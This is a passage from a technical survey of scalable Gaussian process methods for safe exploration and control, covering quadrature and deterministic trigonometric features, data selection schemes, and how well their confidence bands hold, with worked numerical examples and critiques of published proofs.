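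Random sampling is a slow way to compute an integral over frequencies. In 2018, Mutný and Krause, in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, replaced it with numerical quadrature, which evaluates the integrand at chosen points and adds up the results with chosen weights. For the squared exponential kernel, they used Gauss–Hermite quadrature. With m frequencies per input variable, placed at the roots of a Hermite polynomial, this rule integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly against a normal density. On a bounded region, a polynomial approximates a cosine very closely, so the error falls extremely fast as m grows. For inputs between 0 and 1 in each of d coordinates, the kernel error is at most

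√(π/2) · d · 2^(d−1) · (e/(4ℓ²m))^m

With one input variable, ℓ = 0.2 and 64 features (from 32 frequencies), the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the typical error of 64 random features is 0.125.

With a kernel error this small, the variance error can stay small even after amplification. With 1,000 observations and σ_n = 1, the variance error is at most 0.002. With σ_n = 0.1, the bound rises to 20, but using 40 frequencies instead of 32 reduces it to about 0.00002.

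Mutný and Krause applied these features mainly to Thompson sampling. Drawing a random function from an exact posterior takes a lot of computation because each new value depends on all the values drawn before. With a finite set of features, the learner draws one set of weights and gets an explicit formula for the whole function, which it can maximize using gradients. For the squared exponential kernel, they proved that the approximation changes the regret bound by at most logarithmic factors. The computation needed to invert the kernel matrix falls from order T³ to order T(ln T)² over T trials. On a test function with 1,024 observations, random features led to variance starvation, while a smaller set of quadrature features reproduced the exact posterior's error bars.

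The method extends to other stationary kernels whose frequency distribution is a product over the coordinates, but the analysis covers only the squared exponential kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan noted in 2019 that a comparable regret guarantee for any other stationary kernel was still an open problem.

Mutný and Krause argued that an optimizer needs an approximation that is accurate over the whole domain, and that methods based on past observations, such as Nyström, provide one only if the data cover the domain. But BKB, a Nyström method published a year later, keeps its error bars accurate everywhere by restoring the missing prior variance. Quadrature features still have the advantage that the user can calculate their error before collecting any data.

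Chowdhury and Gopalan used quadrature features to build a confidence band with an added term of order B√ε n². The band is meant to hold for all inputs and all rounds up to a fixed T, even if the noise has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. To limit the effect of extreme readings, the learner discards any reading whose contribution to a feature direction is too large.

This proof has a gap that matters for safe exploration. It conditions on all inputs up to the current round and assumes the noise in earlier readings still has mean zero. If the learner used those readings to choose later inputs, the inputs carry information about the noise, and the step fails. The gap does not affect the bound on the effect of kernel error, which does not involve the noise.

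### A regular grid of waves

In August 2026, Julius Jagdt and colleagues avoided both the gap and the growth with n² in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. Their method, the deterministic trigonometric feature GP (DTF-GP), compares the approximate prediction directly with the true function instead of with the exact GP. It is intended for a predictive controller that has a rough physical model of a machine and learns the model's error f as a function of state and control input.

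The user first chooses a period T_j for each input variable, longer than the range of that variable. The frequencies then form a regular grid,

ω_q = (q₁/T₁, …, q_d/T_d)

where q is a vector of integers. The waves for q and −q are the same up to sign, so the method keeps one of each pair. Each frequency has a spectral weight

λ_q = C exp(−Σ_j a_j q_j²/T_j²)

which sets how much the wave contributes to the prior. To imitate a squared exponential kernel with length scales ℓ_j, the user sets a_j = 2π²ℓ_j² and chooses C to match the prior variance. In practice, C and the a_j are kernel parameters that the user fits to data.

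The grid is infinite, so the method keeps only frequencies inside an ellipsoid,

Σ_j a_j q_j²/T_j² ≤ r²

This choice keeps the largest weights for any given number of frequencies. The features are a constant √λ₀ and, for each retained frequency, √(2λ_q) cos(2πω_qᵀx) and √(2λ_q) sin(2πω_qᵀx). Q retained frequencies give M = 2Q + 1 features. The mean and variance follow from the same Bayesian linear regression as for random Fourier features.

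### The band and its two extra terms

The theorem assumes that f belongs to the function space of the full, infinite grid and has norm at most B there. Let Pf be the part of f made up of the retained waves, so that f − Pf is the projection error. Let Φ be the matrix of features at the n tried inputs, and let V = ΦᵀΦ + σ_n² I. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and all n,

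|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ |f(x) − Pf(x)| + β̃ σ̃(x)

β̃ = B + (R/σ_n) √( 2 ln( √det(I + ΦᵀΦ/σ_n²) / δ ) ) + (1/σ_n) ‖Φᵀ(Pf − f)‖_{V⁻¹}

In the last term, Pf − f is the vector of projection errors at the tried inputs, and ‖v‖_{V⁻¹} means √(vᵀV⁻¹v).

The first two terms of β̃ are the same as in the exact band, except that the determinant uses the approximate kernel. The noise term covers adaptively chosen data because it comes from the same inequality as before and the features are fixed in advance. Only the projection terms are new. The one outside β̃ is the part of f(x) that no combination of the features can produce. The one inside β̃ arises because the readings at the tried inputs include this missing part of f, and the regression fits the available features to it.

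If the projection error is at most e at every input, the term inside β̃ is at most √n · e/σ_n. This term plays the same role as B√λ_max/σ_n does for inducing points. The error grows with √n instead of n² because the proof does not require the approximate posterior to be close to the exact one. Jagdt and colleagues present their bound as the first uniform one for a scalable GP, but BKB already had one.

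Variance starvation can still occur here, but under the theorem's assumptions the low variance is justified. If f is within e of a sum of M known waves, data from one region determine that sum elsewhere, and the band adds e to cover the difference. The certificate for an action far from the data then depends heavily on the assumed kernel and on B.

### Calculating the projection error in advance

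Proposition 4 supplies the limit e for the weights above:

e ≤ 2B · ( (C S/√det D̃) ∫_{r−ρ}^∞ exp(−(t − ρ)²) t^(d−1) dt )^(1/2)

Here D̃ is the diagonal matrix with entries a_j/T_j², ρ is half the square root of its trace, and S is the surface area of the unit sphere in d dimensions. The proof bounds the error by 2B times the square root of the total discarded weight, then replaces the sum over the grid with an integral, using ρ to account for the size of a grid cell. A user can evaluate the integral numerically before collecting any data. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to the discarded waves would replace 2B with B, so the published bound is at least twice as large as necessary.

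The next table shows how quickly the error falls in one dimension. The kernel has prior variance 0.5, length scale 0.5 and period 15, with σ_n = 0.2 and B = 2. The table uses the tighter limit, B times the square root of the discarded weight.

| Highest q kept | Features | Limit e | Added to β̃, n = 200 | Added to β̃, n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.23 | 17 | 166 |
| 20 | 41 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 4 |
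| 30 | 61 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With 21 features, the term inside β̃ would make the band useless, even though an error of 0.23 might look tolerable. With 61 features, the approximation adds almost nothing to the band. For a squared exponential kernel, r² needs to grow only in proportion to ln n to keep the added term constant, so the number of features grows as (ln n)^(d/2).

Jagdt and colleagues measured the width of the band with these kernel settings. They generated random sums of squared exponential functions on [−5, 5], took 200 noisy observations of each, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds at δ = 0.05. As the number of frequencies rose, the band narrowed towards that of the exact GP. Most of the extra width came from the term inside β̃, and the projection error outside it was barely visible. They computed B from the true function, which a user would not have, and did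 not measure how often f fell outside the band.

### From the band to a safe controller

Jagdt and colleagues use the band in SafeMPC, a predictive controller that Koller and colleagues proposed in 2018 for exact GPs. SafeMPC needs a known safe region and a backup controller that can keep the machine inside it indefinitely. Like the predictive controllers in the first section, it computes a set containing the states the machine could reach at each planned step, and rejects any plan whose sets violate a constraint. The last set must also lie inside the safe region. The size of the sets depends on the confidence band, a limit on how steeply the model error can change, and the error from linearizing the physical model. If SafeMPC later finds no acceptable plan, it can finish the previous one and switch to the backup controller.

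The machine has n_x state variables, and a separate DTF-GP learns the model error for each. Each band fails with probability at most δ. According to Corollary 6, if the first planning problem has a solution, all states and control inputs satisfy their constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − n_x·δ. The experiments use two state variables and δ = 0.05, so this lower bound is 90%.

The experiments simulated an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The physical model was linear and assumed a mass of 0.149 kg. The learner had to estimate the physical model's remaining error as a function of angle, angular velocity and torque, starting from data collected inside the safe region. It chose plans that passed through states where the model was most uncertain.

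Jagdt and colleagues adjusted r so that the limit on the projection error was one hundredth of the noise standard deviation. With 400 observations, the projection-error term in β̃ is at most 0.2, while B contributes 20. In 50 runs, the DTF-GP collected about as much information on the model error as the exact GP did for every initial data set size they tried. The trajectories covered similar regions and stayed within the bounds.

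They measured computation time in a second set of 100 runs, resetting the system after each step and adding each new sample to the model. The exact GP took longer per step as the initial data set grew, while the DTF-GP's time hardly changed, so the DTF-GP was faster for larger data sets. Adding an observation to the DTF-GP takes order M² operations, regardless of how many observations it already has. The DTF-GP's time varied more between runs because the number of features depended on the fitted kernel parameters.

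These results show that an approximation with a proved band need not slow exploration in a problem with three input variables. They are weaker evidence for the certificate as a whole, because Jagdt and colleagues estimated B offline from noise-free samples of the model error, which an engineer with a real machine would not have. The team also fitted the kernel to the initial data, whereas the theorem takes it as given. The comparison with the exact GP is still fair, because they used the same procedure for both models.

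### The kernel is periodic

Because all the frequencies lie on a regular grid, every function in the model repeats with period T_j in coordinate j. In the pendulum experiments, the period was 1.2 times the range of each variable. The angle ran from −1.25 to 1.25 radians, so its period was 3, and in the model the two ends of the range were 0.5 apart. Unless the length scale is much shorter than 0.5, measurements near one end reduce the reported uncertainty near the other, where the pendulum may behave differently.

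Jagdt and colleagues show that the resulting error is small if the period T is long enough. For one variable with range L and length scale ℓ, the error is at most a constant times exp(−(T − L)²/(2ℓ²)). In the one-dimensional study, the gap T − L was 10 length scales, which makes the exponential about 10⁻²². With T = 1.2L, the gap is 0.2L. The exponential falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ when the gap is five length scales, so ℓ could be at most L/25, and a smoother function would need a longer period.

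The band in Theorem 2 does not include this error, because the theorem assumes that f belongs to the periodic space. Few functions in practice strictly do. With these weights, functions in the space are so smooth that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. An equally smooth nonperiodic function can come very close to the space but cannot belong to it. A complete certificate would therefore need to bound the distance from f to a periodic function and add that bound to e in both places, and B would have to bound the norm of that periodic function. Allowing a gap of five length scales makes the extra term tiny but requires four or five more frequencies along each axis when r = 4.

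### The number of features grows exponentially with dimension

The retained frequencies fill an ellipsoid, so their number grows with its volume. The table assumes a cut-off of 10 frequencies along each axis and the processor from the first section, which performs 10¹¹ operations a second.

| Input variables | Features M | Memory for V | Time for one variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 kB | 4 nanoseconds |
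| 2 | 314 | 0.8 MB | 1 microsecond |
| 3 | 4,200 | 140 MB | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 4 | 49,000 | 19 GB | 24 milliseconds |
| 6 | 5 million | 210 TB | 4.5 minutes |

The DTF-GP is faster than an exact GP only when there are more observations than features. With this cut-off, that means more than 4,200 observations in three dimensions and more than 5 million in six. The rectangular grid used by quadrature features would require even more, since with the same cut-off it would have 21⁶, or about 86 million, features in six dimensions.

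The cut-off depends on how many length scales fit into the range of a variable. With r = 4 and T = 1.2L, a cut-off of 10 corresponds to a length scale of about a ninth of the range. If f varies slowly along some axes, the ellipsoid is thin in those directions and contains far fewer frequencies, so a six-dimensional problem is feasible if f changes quickly in only two or three of its variables.

Unlike inducing points, fixed waves must represent f even in parts of the state space that the machine never visits, which is wasteful if the machine keeps repeating one motion.

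Rougher kernels also need more features. The spectral weights of a Matérn kernel shrink only as a power of the frequency, so keeping √n · e/σ_n constant requires a number of features that grows as n^(d/(2ν)). With ν = 3/2, the usual choice in safe tuning, the number grows as n^(1/3) for one variable and as n for three, so the approximation saves no computation with three variables. The corresponding condition for inducing points, λ_max ≤ σ_n², requires about n^(1/4) points for one variable and n^(1/2) for three. Proposition 4 covers only the squared exponential kernel, and Jagdt and colleagues leave other kernels to future work.

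Mutný and Krause dealt with high dimensions by assuming that f is a sum of functions that each depend on only a small group of variables. The number of features then grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group. With a cut-off of 10, six variables split into three separate pairs need about 940 features instead of 5 million. A safety certificate would also depend on the assumption that variables in different pairs do not interact. This is usually false for a robot arm, because its joints exert forces on one another.

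## Conditioning exactly on less data

The methods above replace the kernel with a simpler one, and their certificates depend on a bound on the resulting error. A learner can avoid this error by keeping the true kernel and computing the exact posterior from fewer observations. Discarding data never lowers a GP's variance, so variance starvation cannot occur, regardless of the number of input variables. The risk comes from how the learner chooses which observations to keep.

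### Why the variance can only rise

The proof takes two lines. As in the argument about SoR, the exact variance at x is the minimum, over all weight vectors w, of

k(x, x) − 2wᵀk(x) + wᵀ(K + σ_n² I)w

Discarding an observation forces its weight to zero, and a minimum over fewer weight vectors cannot be lower.

The same argument applies if the learner replaces the observations with a few weighted sums of them, such as averages, because this also restricts w.

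The simplest scheme keeps a fixed fraction of the data. Keeping every hundredth reading leaves a controller with less data to process, but it makes the GP's posterior standard deviation about ten times as large wherever sensor noise is the main source of uncertainty. A sparse GP with inducing points still averages the noise over all the readings.

### Ten readings at one gain

The learner can sometimes compress data without losing anything. Suppose the press runs ten cycles at the same gain, with a noise variance of 0.01 per reading, and the readings average 0.3. As noted in the first section, the learner can replace them with a single observation of 0.3 with noise variance 0.001 and get the same posterior. The determinant and β also stay the same. The table uses B = 2, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a prior variance of 1.

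| Data kept | Standard deviation | β | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten readings | 0.03 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| Their average, with noise variance 0.001 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| One reading of 0.3 | 0.10 | 5.7 | −0.27 |

With the average, the learner can certify this gain from the data, but with one reading it cannot.

*Scaling Gaussian Process Optimization by Evaluating a Few Unique Candidates Multiple Times* (Calandriello, Carratino et al., 2022) describes an optimizer based on this property. It selects a candidate by a standard rule such as GP-UCB, then evaluates it σ_n²(C² − 1)/σ²(x) times, rounded down but at least once, where C is a constant above 1. These repeats shrink the standard deviation by at most a factor of about C, so the candidate remains a reasonable choice throughout.

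If the optimizer has already tried a candidate r times, σ²(x) is at most about σ_n²/r. With C² = 2, the next visit therefore at least roughly doubles the number of trials of that candidate. The optimizer switches candidates on the order of γ_T times in T trials, and its kernel matrix needs only one row per distinct candidate. For A candidates, the running time is of order T + Aγ_T³ + γ_T⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound is about C times that of exact GP-UCB.

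The paper's formula for the mean uses the sum of the readings at each candidate, but it should use their average, because only the average reproduces the exact posterior. With the sum, ten readings of 0.3 would give a predicted margin of nearly 3.

Calandriello and colleagues tested two versions on the same 12,416 neural network designs they had used for BBKB, with 40 runs per method. Both versions achieved regret comparable to BBKB's, tried fewer distinct designs and finished sooner. The speedup was smaller than the theory suggests, because BBKB also tends to return to the same designs. The team tuned each method for low regret and set no safety constraint.

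A safe explorer could easily adopt the idea, because repeating a certified action adds no risk if the band holds. With the exact band, the learner can also decide after each reading whether to repeat the action, as long as the average includes every reading. But a moving robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, and repeats help little when the noise is low. The method also fails if one trial affects the next, as can happen with repeated medical tests on one patient.

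### When the choice depends on the noise

The proof of the exact band requires each reading's noise to average zero, given everything that happened before it. If the learner uses a reading's value to decide whether to keep it, the noise in the kept readings may no longer average zero.

As an extreme example, suppose a gain has a true margin of −0.05, and the learner takes 1,000 readings there but keeps only the 100 highest. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise in those 100 readings averages about 0.18. The GP's standard deviation is 0.01, and the usual formula gives β = 6.3, so the band extends only 0.06 either side of the mean. Its lower edge is about 0.06, so the learner certifies an unsafe gain. Discarding 900 readings increases the GP's variance, but keeping only the highest ones biases its mean upward.

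BKB avoids this problem, even though its inducing points depend on past noise, because every reading still contributes to the mean.

The exact theorem applies to the kept data if the learner decides whether to keep each reading before seeing it. For example, the learner might keep a reading only if the current standard deviation at its input exceeds a threshold s. Each kept reading provides at least ½ ln(1 + s²/σ_n²) of information, so the learner keeps at most γ_n divided by this amount. With s = σ_n, it keeps at most about 2.9γ_n readings, but it stops keeping readings at an input once the standard deviation there falls to σ_n. With s = σ_n/10, it can reach a much narrower band but may need up to about 200γ_n readings.

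A learner may also discard readings by age. If it always keeps the last 100, the noise doesn't affect which readings it keeps, so the learner only has to divide δ among the windows. A controller that runs for an hour at 100 hertz goes through 360,000 windows. In the earlier example with B = 2, δ = 0.01 and a log-determinant of 20, dividing δ among them raises β from 7.4 to 9.4.

If the choice depends on the noise, the learner can still get a valid band by dividing δ among all the subsets it might have chosen. This widens the band considerably. There are about e²⁰⁹ ways to choose 30 readings from 12,765, so at δ = 0.01 the noise part of β is at least 20.7, compared with a minimum of 3.0 for a subset fixed in advance.

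A better solution is to discard data only when computing the variance. If μ, σ and β come from all the data and σ_kept from any subset, then

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) ≤ βσ_kept(x)

This holds no matter how the learner chose the subset. The learner still computes the full mean, which is fast, but avoids the n² operations needed for the full variance.

### Choosing data for each decision

A safety filter checks another controller's commands and changes them as little as possible when they might violate a constraint. In *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2023) choose a new subset of 30 or 40 observations every time the filter runs. Like the controller of Kazemian and colleagues, their filter predicts the rate of change of a certificate function. It requires the lower edge of the GP band on this rate to stay above a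 limit.

At each state, one direction of the control input raises the certificate function fastest, and the GP's mean estimates this direction. If the uncertainty in this direction is small enough, the filter can find an acceptable input. The algorithm therefore selects the observation that the kernel relates most closely to this direction, rules out any others strongly correlated with that observation, and repeats. In a small test system, a version without the correlation check chose its points from one dense cluster, and the filter often found no acceptable input.

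Selecting M of n observations takes order nM operations, and computing the posterior takes order M³. Choi and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the noise and the correlations, their ranking maximizes a lower bound on how much the chosen data reduce uncertainty in the important direction. They assume the confidence band is valid and tune β on the training data. Their choice of data depends on the GP's mean, and therefore on past noise, so the exact theorem does not justify the band for the selected subset.

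They tested the method on a simulated five-link walking robot whose mass and inertia were twice those in its nominal model. With all 12,765 observations, the controller took 238.3 milliseconds per step on average, far above the target of 25. With 30 selected observations, it took 22.9 milliseconds, and the robot completed all 15 steps of the test. With a controller that used only the nominal model, the robot fell on the fourteenth step.

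In the hardware experiment, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it without moving more than 0.35 metres from the centre of its track. Selecting 40 of 6,957 observations reduced the average computation time from 60.4 to 11.8 milliseconds. The cart stayed within its limits in all ten runs and balanced the pole in six. The absence of violations is encouraging, but with only ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 26%.

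The filter could regain a certificate if it computed the mean and β from all the data and used the selected points only for the variance. One version of the algorithm already computes the full mean to find the important direction. Factorizing the kernel matrix for 12,765 observations would take about seven seconds on the processor assumed earlier, and the engineer could do this before the robot starts.

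### Measuring only when the model is too uncertain

In event-triggered learning, the controller adds an observation only when its model becomes too uncertain for the task. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a control barrier function. The machine's response is f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input and f and g are unknown. The safety filter works only if the estimate of g exceeds its error bound, because otherwise the controller cannot determine which way an input will push the machine.

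The trigger fires when the estimate falls to 1 + ε times the error bound, where ε is a small value that the user sets. A reading at u = 0 would provide no information about g, so the controller also increases the size of the input in a direction that the safety condition allows. The team proves that one reading then restores the required accuracy at that state, and that the time between triggers cannot shrink to zero.

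The controller decides to take each reading before that reading's noise occurs, as the exact band requires. But Lederer and colleagues use a band that treats f and g as random draws from a GP, and they prove that it holds separately for each data set. The system is safe between two updates with probability at least 1 − δ, and over N updates with probability at least 1 − Nδ.

In the simulation, a car that is set to travel at 24 metres per second follows one travelling at 14. The controller collected 116 observations, and the car never came too close. With δ = 0.01, however, 1 − Nδ is negative after 116 updates, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole run. A smaller δ would fix this and widen the band only slightly, because the band's width depends on δ only through a logarithm. For unlimited runs, the paper suggests shrinking δ with each update, but its formula needs N² in place of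 N for the failure probabilities to have a finite sum. If a norm bound B is available, the exact band covers all updates at once.

A comparison controller that updated its model at regular intervals found no acceptable input after about 6 seconds and violated the constraint. That controller also lacked the enlarged inputs, so the simulation does not show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the updates.

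### A fixed memory and bounded noise

If the noise can never exceed a known limit ρ, the learner can discard data by any rule. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use an earlier result of this kind. For n kept readings and a GP with noise variance ρ², it states that

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √( B² + n − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y )

The proof treats the noise values, each divided by ρ, as n additional coordinates of the unknown function. The squared norm of the enlarged function is at most B² + n. The data determine a part of this function with squared norm yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y, and only the remainder can cause an error. The argument does not use probability, so the bound holds even if the learner keeps the readings with the most misleading noise.

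The disadvantage is that the deterministic bound must allow for noise that pushes every reading in the same direction. Suppose the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and B = 2. After 1,000 repeats at one input, the probabilistic band extends about 0.02 to either side of the mean, whereas the deterministic band still extends about 0.08. The deterministic bound also requires that the noise never exceed ρ in magnitude. The paper states this condition but also describes the noise as normal with standard deviation ρ, which would exceed ρ in about a third of readings.

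Gutierrez and Hoagg keep 100 observations, 50 for accuracy near the current state and 50 for coverage elsewhere. Every millisecond, a new observation joins the local group, and the local one with the least influence on the current prediction moves to the coverage group. The algorithm then deletes the observation in the coverage group that is most correlated with the rest of the data. Updating the posterior takes order p² operations instead of p³, where p is the number of observations kept.

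This rule uses only the inputs, not the measured values. The probabilistic theorem still would not cover it directly, because the noise in a reading affects where the machine goes next, which affects whether the rule keeps that reading. The deterministic bound avoids this problem.

They prove that the machine satisfies its constraints for as long as its equations of motion have a solution, assuming the controller acts continuously. In simulations of a pendulum and a wheeled robot among obstacles, the controller instead held each input for a millisecond and still violated no constraints. Keeping the very wide initial error bound was also safe, but the filter then overrode the robot's intended commands throughout the run. Updating the model removed most of this interference.

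### Local models and their borders

A learner can also keep its data and divide it among many small GPs, each covering one region of the input space. A prediction then uses only the observations in one region. In 2021, a group including Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche proposed such a method for safety-critical control, with the local models arranged in a tree that grows as data arrive. Gutierrez and Hoagg object that the method's memory requirements keep growing with the data stream.

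Each local GP has at least the variance of the exact GP, by the two-line proof. If the learner fixes the regions in advance and divides δ among them, the exact band holds in every region, because a reading's input determines its region before the noise occurs. With 1,000 regions, β in the earlier example rises from 7.4 to 8.6. If the tree redraws its borders using later inputs, the grouping can depend on noise, so this argument fails.

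Hard borders can also stop safe exploration. In the first section, two trials on the press certified gains up to 2.48. Suppose a border lies at 2.3 and the region beyond it contains no data. The mean there is zero and the standard deviation is 1, so the lower edge drops to about −5 at the border. The learner can never certify a gain beyond 2.3, however many readings it takes below it. It can cross the border only if the model for the next region also uses readings from just outside that region.

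Even where both neighbouring models have data, their predictions can jump at the border. If both bands are valid, the means differ by at most the sum of the two half-widths, and the certificate for a single action remains correct. A controller is more sensitive to the jump, because its commands may switch rapidly as the machine moves back and forth across the border. The usual barrier-function proofs also require commands that vary smoothly with the state.

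Gutierrez and Hoagg handle the same kind of jump over time, since their model changes every millisecond. They take a weighted average of the old and new means, shifting the weight smoothly from old to new, and average the error bounds with the same weights. If each mean is within its bound of f, the averaged mean is within the averaged bound of f. The same method would work across a border between regions.

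Other ways of combining local models can be unsafe. One common approach multiplies their predicted distributions. If two models have no data and each predicts a variance of 1, their product has a variance of only 0.5, although the exact GP's variance is 1.

### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

Keeping a subset and averaging repeats are special cases of conditioning on weighted sums of the readings. Wenger and colleagues' computation-aware GPs, first proposed in 2022, use this more general form. Let S be a matrix with n rows and i columns, each column holding the weights of one sum. The learner conditions on the i numbers Sᵀy, which gives

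μ_S(x) = k(x)ᵀ C y

σ_S²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ C k(x)

C = S (Sᵀ(K + σ_n² I)S)⁻¹ Sᵀ

The exact posterior has (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ in place of C. The difference between σ_S² and the exact variance is the uncertainty that further computation could remove.

The choice of columns matters as much as their number. For the ten repeats on the press, a single column of ones is equivalent to averaging the readings and loses no information about f. A column that subtracts the second reading from the first cancels f and leaves only noise, so the standard deviation of f stays at 1.

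If each observation appears in only one column, computing a variance takes about n + i² operations once the learner has computed the kernel values. With 10,000 observations and 100 columns, this is 20,000 operations instead of 10⁸, so it is about as fast as a sparse GP with 100 inducing points.

Wenger and colleagues developed these models for regression. A safety certificate would have to address the same problem that arises in data selection, because many natural ways of choosing S use the readings. For example, the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver, picks each new direction using the part of y that it has not yet fitted. Even a fixed S can create a problem if it combines readings at different inputs, because the noise in one reading may have determined where the learner took the next. The learner can avoid both problems by using σ_S only as an upper limit on the exact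 standard deviation and computing the mean and β from all the data.

Computing that mean without a Cholesky factorization requires an iterative solver. Lin describes such solvers as approximate inference in the exact model, because they keep the kernel and stop at a chosen numerical tolerance. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues ran an iterative solver on more than 300 million observations in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (2025). They prove that the mean converges in expectation, but a certificate requires a bound on the error of the particular solution it uses.

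If the solver stops with weights v, the remaining error in the equations is r = y − (K + σ_n² I)v. The mean at x is then off by at most √k(x, x) · ‖r‖/σ_n, which is easy to compute, and the learner can add this amount to the band. With σ_n = 0.1, k(x, x) = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.0001, it adds 0.001.

The expression at the start of this section is an upper bound on the exact variance for any weights w, so the learner can stop the solver at any point and use its current weights. Evaluating the expression still takes order n² operations for each input, which is practical for certifying a few actions between trials but too slow for a controller that needs many variances every millisecond.

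## Using a sparse model without a proof and checking its error bars on data

Many engineers use a sparse GP in a safety-critical controller without proving that its error bars are valid. They pick a fast approximation, measure its coverage (the fraction of held-out readings, which were not used for fitting, that fall inside its intervals), and widen the intervals if the coverage is too low. They do this partly for speed and partly because the theorems depend on a kernel and a norm bound B that may be wrong for a real machine. A coverage check tests the fitted model whatever the source of its errors.

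### Predictive control and model race cars

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) combines an approximate physical model with a GP that learns the model's error. It uses the FITC approximation and chooses new inducing points at every time step, along the path planned at the previous step. Successive plans are usually similar, so the approximation is accurate along the new path, where the controller uses it. In the paper's illustration, the sparse and exact variances agree closely along the planned path and differ away from it.

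The controller must satisfy each constraint with a set probability at every planned step. To check this within milliseconds, it linearizes the physical model and treats every future state as normally distributed. Hewing and colleagues accept these shortcuts "at the cost of strict guarantees". In their simulation of an underwater vehicle, the vehicle could violate each constraint with a probability of up to 2.28% per step, a margin of two standard deviations. At ten steps a second, a vehicle that stayed at this margin could violate the constraint about 14 times a minute. They also ran the method on remote-controlled race cars, sending a new command every 20 milliseconds, and report better performance and safety than with the physical model alone.

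*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) applies the same idea to a simulated race. The controller must keep the car's predicted position away from the edge of the track by a multiple of the position's largest standard deviation. For a 95% probability of staying on the track, that multiple is 2.45. The probability is correct if the position is normally distributed with the predicted covariance, but the design does not limit the sparse GP's error. In the simulations, the learning controller had better lap times and kept to the track better than one without learning. This supports using the GP, but it does not test whether the car stays on the track 95% of the time.

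### Learning the surface of an obstacle

*Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee, 2025) uses a sparse GP to learn the shape of an obstacle. The training points are labelled 0 on the surface, 1 just outside and −1 just inside. The robot uses the learned function as its control barrier function.

The tests used a simulated robot arm moving around a model rabbit and a real 27-gram quadrotor flying around a chair. For the chair, the GP had 2,201 training points, and the sparse version used a third as many inducing points. Each evaluation took about 6.5 milliseconds with the sparse GP and 11 with the exact one. The quadrotor never hit the chair, even though all three of its reference paths led through it.

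The barrier-function theorem guarantees only that the robot stays outside the learned surface, which differs slightly from the real one. For the rabbit, Khan and colleagues measured this mismatch as 0.011 with the exact GP and 0.042 with the sparse one. The barrier function never became negative, which they take as a sign that the robot was safe. But the function's value comes from the same GP, so it would not reveal an error in the learned surface.

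They also give the uncertainty the wrong sign. Their barrier function is μ + 4σ², but a cautious robot would subtract a multiple of the uncertainty. Far from the data, the mean is near zero and the variance is at its largest, so the function is positive and the robot treats unexplored space as safe. The formulas for the quadrotor's controller do subtract the variance terms, so they don't match the function that the safety theorem covers. The flights are evidence that the learned surface was good enough near the chair, where data were dense, but they barely test the error bars.

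### Coverage on a polynomial system and three water tanks

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage directly in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. Their method assumes a known linear model of a process and uses a GP to learn the rest. At each step, the controller picks the safe input closest to that of a standard linear controller. An input counts as safe if it makes a Lyapunov function decrease for every process within the GP's confidence band.

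Their Theorem 4.1 states that the process then stays in a safe set with high probability. The theorem assumes that the band contains the true function, so it does not show whether a sparse GP's band is valid. It also covers only steps at which the controller fully meets the safety condition. When no input meets the condition, the controller may relax it at a penalty.

The first test system has two state variables, and the linear model's error is a quadratic function. The table compares nominal 95% intervals from an exact GP with those from sparse GPs.

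| GP | Root-mean-square error | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 80 observations | 0.41 | 90% | 0.27 s |
| 10 inducing points | 0.67 | 90% | 0.01 s |
| 20 inducing points | 3.23 | 5% | 0.01 s |
| 30 inducing points | 2.35 | 15% | 0.01 s |
| 40 inducing points | 1.81 | 10% | 0.01 s |

With 20 or more inducing points, both the error bars and the mean failed, and the mean's predictions were worse than always guessing the average of the test data. With a fixed kernel and noise level, adding an inducing point cannot worsen the variational approximation as a whole, so the likely cause is a poor fit of the kernel or the inducing points. The coverage check exposed a model that no one should use. The two results of 90% are less informative. All the percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests a test set of about 20 points. If so, 18 of 20 points fell inside the intervals, and the true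 coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

The second system has three connected water tanks, with one valve for each tank.

| GP | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 | Average coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 200 observations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66.5 s |
| 10 inducing points | 80.5% | 72.5% | 93% | 82% | 0.03 s |
| 20 inducing points | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 0.03 s |
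| 40 inducing points | 100% | 83% | 100% | 94.3% | 0.03 s |

With 20 inducing points, the average coverage is almost exactly the nominal 95%, but about one test point in six falls outside the intervals for tank 2. A controller that relied on the average would be overconfident about that tank and overcautious about the other two.

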